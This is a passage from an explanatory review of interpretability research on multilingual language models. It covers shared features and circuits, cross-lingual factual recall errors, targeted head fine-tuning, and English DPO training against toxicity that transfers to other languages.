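Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the swap. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23.

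The proportion of features active in both languages varied widely between models. It was 87% to 96% of the 128 active features in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose from just over a tenth in the earliest layers tested to over half in the last.

Swaps were more disruptive in layers with more sharing. In layers where over 60% of the features were shared, the average divergence was 1.58, and the swap changed the model's top prediction 33% of the time. Nearly all of these layers were in Gemma. In layers with less than 15% sharing, the divergence was 0.20 and the top prediction changed 15% of the time. Some of this difference is expected because the swap replaced about 114 features in the first group and 15 in the second. But the divergence per swapped feature was also slightly higher in the first group (0.014 compared with 0.012). If being active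 in both languages made features interchangeable, Gemma's swaps should have caused much less divergence per feature.

Dividing total disruption by the number of features can also make a layer look better than it is. In Qwen3-1.7B, the disruption per feature fell from 0.042 in layer 16 to 0.0085 in layer 26, while the number of shared features rose from about 15 to 80. Multiplied together, these give a total disruption of about 0.62 in layer 16 and 0.68 in layer 26. Each shared feature looks more interchangeable in layer 26, but swapping all of them disturbs the model about as much as in layer 16.

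#### How much of the disruption comes from language

The swaps between languages did less harm than values from a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and less harm than shuffled values in 13 of 14. The shared features therefore carry some information specific to the problem.

Bogdanov and Huang's same-language control swaps a solution's feature values with its own, which changes nothing by design. The most useful comparison, which they don't include, would swap values between two separate English solutions to the same problem. Those solutions would also differ in wording and feature values, so the swap would show how much disruption occurs without any change of language.

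A related difficulty is that the test matches positions by counting tokens back from the end of each solution, so the twentieth token from the end might be a number in German and a verb in English. Swapping feature values between these tokens could disturb the model even if both languages used every feature in the same way.

There was also a mismatch in scale, because Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on standardised activations but gave them unstandardised ones in the main swapping test. When they repeated the test with standardised activations on six layers, the disruption per feature in the two Qwen layers became six and nine times as large. The comparison between the two types of SAE came out the same way in those two layers but reversed in three of the other four. In the Gemma layer they tried, standardised activations produced no valid swaps, so Gemma's nearly complete sharing may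 partly result from the mismatch.

The study is good evidence that we can't assume features active in two languages are interchangeable, but we can't use it to determine how many are.

### Shared activity without shared effect

A feature's effect depends on both its activation and what later layers do with it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French and Chinese equivalents, so English is in this sense the model's default. For example, if such a feature has an activation of 4 and connections of 0.5 to "large" and 0.1 to "grand", it adds 2 to the logit of "large" but only 0.4 to that of "grand". To answer in French, the model then also needs a feature that promotes French words, even though the shared feature is equally active in both languages.

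Other features are active in every language but have little influence on the answer in some of them. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of Claude's graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Some of the other 10 may have narrowly missed the cut-off. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly noticed that some features with a large effect on a grammar classifier had much less effect on the text the model generated.

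A feature may also have the same effect in every language but respond to something trivial. Bogdanov and Huang looked at the text that activated the features shared most consistently in four layers. Many responded to the full stop or colon at the end of an answer, and one responded to the verb that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish. These features help to organise a solution but don't do any arithmetic. The search covered only features active at the last token before the answer, where such markers would be most common, so it could have missed shared features for arithmetic steps that are active earlier.

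### How a decomposition can create or hide sharing

The features depend on the SAE or transcoder used, and two of these can describe the same model differently. Bogdanov and Huang showed this by keeping the model unchanged and training a second SAE for every layer, with an extra term that rewards similar features for all solutions to the same problem.

| Model | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Shared features, second SAE | Layers with less disruption per feature in second SAE |
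|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

The second SAE made the languages' features more similar in nearly every layer, but swapping them became less disruptive per feature in only half the layers. In the last Phi layer tested, sharing rose from 16% to 39% while the disruption per feature doubled. The way an SAE is trained can therefore raise an overlap score even if the features become less interchangeable.

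The text used to train an SAE can have a similar effect. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English, then replaced Llama's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On a scale where 100% means no decline and 0% means the same performance as with the activations set to zero, the SAE scored 93% in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. An SAE trained on little Chinese text is unlikely to learn features that occur only in Chinese, so that information would end up in the reconstruction error. Most of the features left to represent Chinese would also be active in English, which would make Chinese look more similar to English than it is.

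Decomposition can also hide sharing. The penalty on active features favors representing an English plural with one "English plural" feature rather than separate "English" and "plural" features. A large SAE might therefore learn a different plural feature for every language, even if the model has one common signal for number. For example, if the English feature has the direction (1, 0.3) and the Chinese feature (1, −0.3), they share their larger component and have a cosine similarity of 0.83. But comparing the features by index would give a Jaccard similarity of 0.

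Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several laboratories reproduced attribution graphs on open models and reported a similar problem with arithmetic. Other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them by a general geometric method. The transcoders instead learned many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, so the graphs did not show the common structure. The researchers also report that error nodes sometimes carry so much of the computation that tracing the circuit becomes impossible.

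The transcoders of Harrasse and colleagues are imperfect in the same way. Training stopped once the features explained just over 70% of the variation in the MLP outputs, so the entropy scores leave out a considerable part of what the MLPs do. If that part is mostly language-specific, the middle layers are less multilingual than they appear.

Training several SAEs on the same model with different random seeds would show how much an overlap score varies by chance. Comparing the features' directions as well as their index numbers would reveal shared signals that an SAE has split into separate features for different languages. Changing a feature by the same amount in two languages and comparing the changes in output would show whether it has the same effect in both.

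## Facts a model recalls in one language and misses in another

A model can use the same components in two languages and still answer a factual question differently in each. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Faris is an American actress, and in English the model answered "Washington". In Italian, it treated Faris as Canadian and answered "Toronto". The Italian failure is puzzling if both languages draw on the same stored facts.

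Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to get from Faris to the United States, the bridge entity, and from there to Washington. The Italian answer is wrong at both steps, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

Sun and colleagues translated 82,020 two-hop questions into seven languages. On their test set, the model answered 23.0% correctly in English, 20.0% in Italian, 19.4% in Chinese, 10.0% in Japanese and 8.8% in Hebrew. It missed more than three-quarters of the questions even in English, so the language of the question can explain only some of its errors.

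### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Sun and colleagues started from the logit difference between the right and wrong answers and worked backwards:

1. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron and head affects the logit difference, and keep those with large effects.
2. For each of these, estimate which earlier neurons and heads act through it. Keep those above a threshold, and repeat until the trace reaches the input.
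3. For each important head, find the token where its attention matters most, then trace which components made the head attend there.

The second step applies attribution patching to pairs of components. An earlier component scores highly if the difference in its activation between the right-answer and wrong-answer runs would improve the answer at the later component. The third step covers attention patterns, which the attribution graphs for Claude did not explain.

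Sun and colleagues labeled neurons by listing the tokens each one promotes and the texts that activate it most, then having GPT-4o write a description. Neuron 1938 in layer 24 promotes "Washington", "DC" and the Chinese word for Washington. It is most active just before the city's name in English, Italian and Spanish texts. A neuron in layer 21 does the same for the United States. Across 100 questions, the circuits for different languages shared many neurons but also included some specific to one language.

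Seven of the ten most important heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Chance can't explain this overlap, but the comparison did not include Italian. It also did not include another task, so some of the seven heads may matter for almost any question.

Sun and colleagues trace the failure to a shared head that attends to the "America" neurons in English but to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. They call this a misaligned attention pathway.

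However, heads attend to token positions rather than to neurons, so this result has two possible explanations. In Italian, the head may attend to the wrong position, or it may work properly and attend to the right position, where earlier layers have already mistakenly written "Canada". Writing "America" at the right position in the Italian run, before the head reads it, would help distinguish these explanations.

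### Removing, restoring and amplifying neurons

Switching off the top 50 neurons in the circuit reduced accuracy almost to zero, and so did switching off the top 40 heads. Switching off random components made almost no difference. The starting accuracy in the head test was 87%, far above the model's score on the full test set, so the head test must have used mostly questions the model could already answer.

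These results show that the model depends on these components, but not that the components are specific to factual questions. Forty heads are 5% of the total, and in Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 important heads was enough to ruin its answers to English maths problems.

Sun and colleagues then switched off the whole model and restored only neurons from the circuit for "Washington". Restoring about 500 of them brought accuracy back to over 60%, while restoring random neurons did not. This test covers only one circuit, and some of its neurons directly promote the word "Washington", so the model might produce that word whatever the question. Testing questions with other answers would show whether the 500 neurons carry out the reasoning or mainly supply the answer.

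In the most informative test, Sun and colleagues amplified the "America" neurons tenfold during the Italian run, and the answer changed from "Toronto" to "Washington". The model named the capital rather than the country, which suggests that the second step, from country to capital, works in Italian once the right country is active. However, a tenfold increase is unnaturally strong, and the result comes from a single question.

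### An error in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) place the failure much later in the model. They asked LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M one-step questions about 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for LLaMA2 and seven for BLOOM. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for "Toronto".

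When LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, its processing went through three stages. It first identified the relation, such as "capital of". From about layer 12, the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible words, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word fell and the word in the question's language overtook it. When the model answered incorrectly, the process was similar until the last stage, when the wrong word overtook the right one.

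If the last layers cause the error, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map for each language,

f(h) = Wh + b

which predicts the final layer's output from the residual stream h at layer 30 in LLaMA2 or layer 21 in BLOOM. They fitted it on questions that the model had answered correctly, then used it in place of the remaining layers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

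This is good evidence that some errors arise late. But the improvement removes only about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. A better shortcut might correct more of them, and some of the rest probably involve facts the models don't know in any language.

### Which parts of recall are independent of language

Patching can test whether a model can use a representation from one language to recall a fact in another. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied the residual stream at the final position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

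For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is" while the Spanish one asks for France's official language. Copying a middle-layer vector from the English prompt into the Spanish one often made the model answer "París", in Spanish. The copied vector therefore contained the relation "capital of" but not yet the output language.

In another experiment, both prompts asked for a capital, but the English one was about France and the Spanish one about Germany. Copying the vector from the English prompt into the Spanish one at somewhat later layers often made the model answer "Berlin", in English. At those layers, the copied vector specified both the relation and the language, while the country still came from the Spanish prompt. The model can therefore apply an English instruction to a Spanish representation of Germany. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the subject and relation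 are largely independent of language, while extracting the answer is specific to the output language.

In the two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation arrived before information about the language. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, both arrived at about the same time. These experiments show how recall works, but they don't show where it fails, because they all used only questions that the models answered correctly.

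### Both errors in one model

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B for two kinds of failure, using one-step questions in English and five other languages. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

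The model can often translate the answers, despite its conversion errors. When Lu and colleagues asked it directly to translate them, it was right 56.1% of the time. They then computed the average difference between its activations on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added it at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. Among questions where the right English answer had appeared, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

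The retrieval errors began earlier. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. Adding an average activation from prompts with five worked examples made the relation appear more often and improved the answers. Together, the two corrections raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

One-step questions can therefore fail at either stage, and two-hop questions add another place for errors:

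| Where the error occurs | What the middle layers contain | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity | The wrong country | Amplifying the right country's neurons |
| Retrieval | No correct answer | A vector from prompts with worked examples |
| Conversion | The correct answer in English | A linear shortcut or a translation vector |

Sun and colleagues' diagnosis is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues because the two mostly concern different questions. For example, a question about the capital of Canada has no bridge entity for the model to get wrong. Both groups also concentrated on questions that the model answers correctly in English, which leaves out facts it never learned. Lu and colleagues included all wrong answers, so some of the retrieval errors they found probably have nothing to do with language. The groups disagree only if each takes its own explanation to account for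 most factual errors.

### When the model knows both facts

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) controlled for missing knowledge more carefully. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept a question only if the model could answer both steps separately in that language and couldn't guess the final answer from an incomplete version of the question.

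Llama still answered only 35% of these questions correctly in English and 30% to 35% in the other languages, so most of its difficulty lies in combining facts, whatever the language. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier research on two-hop questions. A larger gap between English and the other languages remained in Qwen, which answered 41% correctly in English and 25% to 33% elsewhere. These comparisons are approximate because the set of questions differs between languages.

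Late conversion probably doesn't explain these failures, because the model could produce the final answer in the same language when asked about the second step alone.

Kim and colleagues looked for heads that help when the model has to work out the bridge entity but matter less when the question names it. They found 70 such heads common to all five languages in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Replacing the outputs of Llama's 70 heads with their averages raised the loss on the right Korean answer by 2.07, which divides its probability by about eight. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised the loss by only 0.05. Each language other than English also had heads of its own, in varying numbers, and removing these did less damage.

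They then doubled the outputs of the common heads on questions the model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. The table shows the percentage of these wrong answers that became correct.

| Language | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 41.0 | 23.0 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 31.7 |
| Japanese | 51.7 | 12.0 |
| Spanish | 36.9 | 34.8 |
| Random heads, average | 10.2 | 5.4 |

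This is strong evidence that the models could often have produced the answer with the heads they already had, but it doesn't show why they failed. The shared heads' outputs were about the same size in successful and failed runs, which counts against Kim and colleagues' suggestion that these heads have too little influence in the failing language. The outputs may instead point in a slightly wrong direction, or other components may counteract them.

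### Facts that stay in one language

Sun and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present and the model only fails to access it. In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest almost the opposite, that models share reasoning across languages but store knowledge separately. In their tests, reasoning that needed no outside facts transferred almost perfectly, while having to retrieve facts hindered transfer.

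To know whether a fact crosses over, researchers need to know which languages the model saw it in. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts and added them to the training text of new bilingual models a chosen number of times in each language. They then fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

where N_A and N_B are the number of times a fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of one appearance in B relative to one in A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters. Reading a fact 100 times in one language was therefore worth about as much as reading it once in the other. At 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 5.9%.

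Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens. Almost nothing transferred between the copies, so separate tokens alone are enough to prevent nearly all transfer of facts. When each pair of matching tokens shared half of its embedding, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

For real languages, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports very limited transfer from English to Persian once the Persian text no longer mentions a fact's subject. This result is compatible with a neuron for the United States that works in many languages, because training text in all those languages mentions the country often. Such a neuron doesn't show that a model can use an obscure fact from one Hindi article in Italian.

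Larger models with further training do better. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered correctly in both the original language and another about half the time, although some of the facts may appear in other languages elsewhere on the web.

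Many of the remaining errors were inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dated the founding of an Indian organisation, Kreeda Bharti, to 1992 when asked in Hindi. In other languages, its answers varied widely but centred on roughly the right year, which wouldn't happen if the model had no access to the fact. Averaging ten answers brought the results in different languages closer together. Piratla and colleagues estimate that the error is random rather than consistent in 90% to 95% of examples.

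That estimate covers all the questions, including those with no error to explain. Suppose the languages disagree on 30% of questions before averaging and 10% afterwards. Random variation would then account for two-thirds of the disagreements, not 90%. Still, the result suggests that these models often have weak access to a fact rather than none. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for 13 models. Thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

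### The same component with a different input

A shared component has the same weights in every language, but its output depends on its input. Suppose a neuron that responds to "America" outputs its input minus 2, or zero if that is negative. If the English prompt gives it an input of 5 and the Italian prompt an input of 1, it outputs 3 in English and 0 in Italian. Switching it off would change only the English answer, so it would look specific to English, even though a stronger input would activate it in Italian too. Shared components don't guarantee equal performance, and circuits traced on failed questions may understate how much two languages could share.

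In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions about short texts. On one test, it scored 80% in English but only 55% in Hindi and Thai. When it answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, they replaced its middle-layer activations with those from the English version. This corrected more answers than using activations from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter, so the later layers could answer correctly when given a better representation of the question. These questions test comprehension rather than stored facts, but factual recall could fail in the same way.

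Names are a common source of poor input. When Piratla and colleagues put the names in a translated question back into their original form, 60% to 70% of the gap between languages disappeared in Gemini 2.0 models. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13% lower accuracy when the two languages use different scripts. Teaching a model to reason about alternative spellings reduced this gap.

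Spelling can't explain the Anna Faris error, because her name is the same in English and Italian. Kim and colleagues also kept the name at the start of each chain in English, and their models still failed many questions in other languages they had answered correctly in English. The rest of the sentence must also affect whether the model connects a familiar name with the right facts.

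## What shared circuits imply for fine-tuning in one language

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, whereas amplifying a neuron or doubling a head's output affects only one run. Fine-tuning on Japanese examples can therefore improve or worsen the model's answers in Italian if the two languages share circuits.

### How a training step in one language affects another

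Let L_ja and L_it be the model's losses on Japanese and Italian questions of the same kind, and let g_ja and g_it be the gradients of these losses with respect to the weights θ. A small training step on Japanese data changes the weights by

Δθ = −η · g_ja

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The Italian loss then changes by approximately

ΔL_it ≈ g_it · Δθ = −η (g_it · g_ja)

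The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight that matters in only one of the languages contributes nothing. If two shared weights have a Japanese gradient of (2, 1) and an Italian gradient of (1, 1), the dot product is 3, and a fine-tuning step on Japanese lowers the Italian loss. With an Italian gradient of (1, −3) instead, the dot product is −1, and the same step raises the Italian loss.

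If two languages use the same circuit in the same way, training in one should help the other. Training in one language can also harm the other through shared weights, either because the two languages need opposite changes or because the training steps are too large. Training only the components specific to Japanese should do little for Italian.

Fine-tuning can give new functions to heads that did little before, and those functions might also work in many languages. A task's existing circuit may therefore not be the best place to train, so a good experiment compares training the circuit with training other heads.

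### Training 40 heads on Japanese questions

Sun and colleagues traced errors on two-hop questions to shared heads that attend to the wrong information. To repair these heads in Qwen2.5-7B, they trained the 40 that ranked highest in attribution patching and kept every other weight fixed. For each training language, they used 2,000 questions that the model answered wrongly in that language but correctly in a high-resource language such as English.

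The table compares this method with fine-tuning the whole model and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The figures are accuracy in per cent after training on Japanese.

| What they trained | Japanese | English | Average of other six | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
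| Nothing | 10.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 15.34 |
| Whole model | 22.4 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 15.17 |
| DPO | 24.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 15.98 |
| Top 20 heads | 19.6 | 27.3 | 16.4 | 18.16 |
| Top 40 heads | 20.3 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 18.64 |
| Top 80 heads | 19.1 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 18.39 |
| Top 160 heads | 19.6 | 27.3 | 16.2 | 18.01 |
| Bottom 100 heads | 17.1 | 26.7 | 16.2 | 17.58 |

Full fine-tuning helped more than head tuning in Japanese, but it nearly halved accuracy in English. Accuracy in most of the other languages changed by less than two points. The paper's introduction describes Arabic accuracy falling from 50% to near zero after Japanese training, but in these results it rose from 11.6% to 13.3%.

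Sun and colleagues also trained the top 40 heads on each of six other languages. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each training language (rows) and test language (columns).

| | Japanese | Chinese | Arabic | Polish | Hebrew | Vietnamese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +10.3 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +0.4 | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| Chinese | +3.4 | +6.6 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +2.7 | +2.1 |
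| Arabic | +4.0 | +1.7 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Polish | +2.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| Hebrew | +2.7 | +2.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Vietnamese | +2.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Italian | +3.4 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +4.1 | +1.2 | +3.3 | +4.3 |

Fine-tuning in one language improved performance in another in all 42 comparisons. The average gain was 2.4 points, compared with 4.7 points in the training language. We would expect this if the languages share a circuit.

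However, the model may have become better at this kind of question in general. Training on Japanese raised English accuracy by 4.4 points, even though the model could already answer the training questions in a high-resource language. Training on Arabic improved Vietnamese accuracy more than training on Vietnamese did. With about 1,000 test questions per language, an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Training the same heads on one-step questions in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from connecting two facts.

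### How much the choice of heads matters

Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average by 2.24 points, about two-thirds of the 3.30 points gained from training the top 40. In the six languages other than English and Japanese, training the bottom 100 worked as well as training the top 160. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing only a few weights, regardless of which heads they belong to.

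This control may make choosing the right heads look less important than it is. In Qwen2.5-7B, groups of seven heads share their key and value weights, which help determine where a head attends and what it copies. Sun and colleagues trained these weights too, so training a low-ranked head could also have changed a high-ranked head in the same group.

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to classify Indonesian text as positive, negative or neutral. They scored each head by how much its response to the text raised the logit of the correct label relative to the other labels. On average, the resulting circuit had 63 of the model's 512 heads.

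They then trained these heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, all related to Indonesian. For comparison, they trained the same number of heads from outside the circuit. They also tested LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The emotion and topic tests were in Indonesian and were not used in training.

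| What they trained | Target language | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random other heads | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| Lowest-scoring heads | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Whole model | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The circuit heads mattered to the original model. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 53% of its Indonesian accuracy, compared with 14% for the random heads. Yet training the circuit improved performance in the target languages by only 0.8 points more than training random heads. In the 3B version of the model, the two methods reached 58.68% and 58.70%, respectively.

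Training the circuit compared better on the other tasks, but not consistently. In the 1B model, it preserved emotion and topic accuracy better than training random heads did. In the 3B model, it did better on emotion but slightly worse on topic. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that random heads provide spare capacity that training can use for the new language. The heads a model relies on are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train.

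### When full fine-tuning collapses

Sun and colleagues also tested their Japanese-trained models on general benchmarks. The table lists some of their results, again as accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Whole model | DPO | Top 40 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, English | 56.8 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 61.1 |
| MMLU, English | 74.7 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 74.1 |
| MMLU, Japanese | 62.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 58.2 |
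| Belebele, Arabic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Belebele, Vietnamese | 83.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 83.8 |

Head tuning preserved the model's abilities much better than full training did. But the fully trained model's MMLU scores of 6.1% and 0.1% are too low for an ordinary loss of knowledge to explain, since guessing among the four options would give about 25%. The same model still scored 83.2% on Arabic reading questions, which also have four options. It probably stopped giving its MMLU answers in the expected form, for instance by writing a name instead of a letter.

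This makes full fine-tuning a weak baseline. A lower learning rate, fewer steps or some general examples in the training data might have prevented the collapse. The results show that head tuning is safer under these settings, but not that full fine-tuning has to damage the model this badly.

The experiments of Nur'aini and colleagues have a similar problem, because they used the same learning rate for every method and didn't tune the baselines separately. In one test, they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy in the target languages fell from 62.6% to 39.5% even though it was trained on those languages, so the training settings were probably unsuitable.

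### Training the parts specific to one language

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that language-specific parts do little for a task. They selected MLP neurons active mainly in one language or a few. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in other languages on XNLI and XQuAD, where the answer to each XQuAD question is in a passage.

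For XNLI, accuracy was almost the same whether training updated Llama's English neurons, the target language's neurons, or both. It was 80.1% or 80.2% for Vietnamese, 74.9% for Hindi, and 69.8% or 70.0% for Urdu. Training random neurons gave similar results.

This result fits the prediction, but the experiment was unlikely to contradict it. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers, which could learn most of the task without the neurons. English examples also probably rarely activate Vietnamese neurons, so training on English would change them little.

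Changing the neurons' activations during the test didn't help consistently either. Setting Llama's Chinese neurons to their average activation cut exact answers on the Chinese XQuAD questions from 56% to 10%. With another method of choosing the neurons, the same change raised the figure to 61%. Fixing a neuron's value also erases whatever it had computed about the question.

#### Fourteen to twenty trained numbers

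Liu and colleagues had more success with attention heads. For each language, they took the 2% of heads with the highest LAHIS scores and trained only one gate per head, 14 to 20 numbers in total. They trained the gates on 200 XQuAD questions, which took about 30 seconds, and tested the result on 800 others.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random gates trained | Selected gates trained |
|---|---|---|---|
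| Aya-23-8B | 55.28 | 56.15 | 61.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.98 | 33.68 | 36.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.53 | 25.15 | 29.03 |

Gates on the selected heads outperformed gates on random heads in all 15 combinations of model and language, so the choice of heads clearly matters here. A gate can't give a head a new function, so the model must already have been computing something useful but weighting it incorrectly.

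Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with Mondal and colleagues', because the selected heads included ones important in every language. Liu and colleagues also trained on questions in the language they were testing, so they didn't measure transfer. Some of the gain may come from learning the format of the task, since Mistral's accuracy rose by 15 points even in English, already its strongest language.

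#### Keeping languages apart

Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, rescale neurons during the run instead of fixing their values. In a few late layers, they replace the activations h with

h_new = h ⊙ (1 − λ · M_shared + α · M_specific)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and each M has a 1 for every neuron of its type and a 0 for the rest. The factor λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones. In a layer with 10 specific and 200 shared neurons, λ is 0.05, so the shared activations shrink by 5%. The researchers choose α for each task and leave English unchanged.

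After steering, average scores rose on all five benchmarks in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.2 and 5.3 points. But some languages scored lower, such as Hindi on XQuAD in Qwen, which fell from 33.1 to 26.0. Most languages' representations became less similar to those of English and formed more distinct clusters. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that transfer works better when languages' representations stay distinct than when they all move closer to English.

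The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Changing the other languages while leaving English alone would tend to make them less similar to English whether or not the change improved performance. On XQuAD and on a test of choosing story endings, the best value of α was also −1, which multiplies the language-specific neurons by zero. These gains therefore came from switching off the neurons that most clearly distinguish the languages, much as pruning heads that interfere with other languages can improve an encoder.

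Shorter answers may explain part of the XQuAD gain. In the German examples, the original Llama gave the right answer and then kept writing, which lowers the score, while the steered model stopped after the answer.

### Training against toxicity in English

Safety training is an important practical case, because developers have done most of it in English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. For one prompt x, DPO minimises

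L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The symbol y⁺ is the non-toxic continuation, and y⁻ is the toxic one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training separates the two continuations.

The researchers then gave each model prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations per prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

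| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The effect was smaller in the larger models, perhaps because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent, with mGPT's median perplexity rising from 18.7 to 23.7.

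Li and colleagues looked for the cause in mGPT. Using an English classifier for toxic text, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promote toxic content and were active on English prompts. Many of the words these neurons promote come from other languages. Reducing the neurons' activations in the original model lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO training also made the neurons less active in every language.

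This is good evidence that shared neurons produce toxic text in many languages, but it doesn't prove that DPO works mainly through these 36 neurons, since training changed other weights too. Holding the neurons at their original activations after training would test this. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on limited data can also reduce toxicity across languages, especially between languages that the model represents similarly.

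### Training models to refuse in 12 languages

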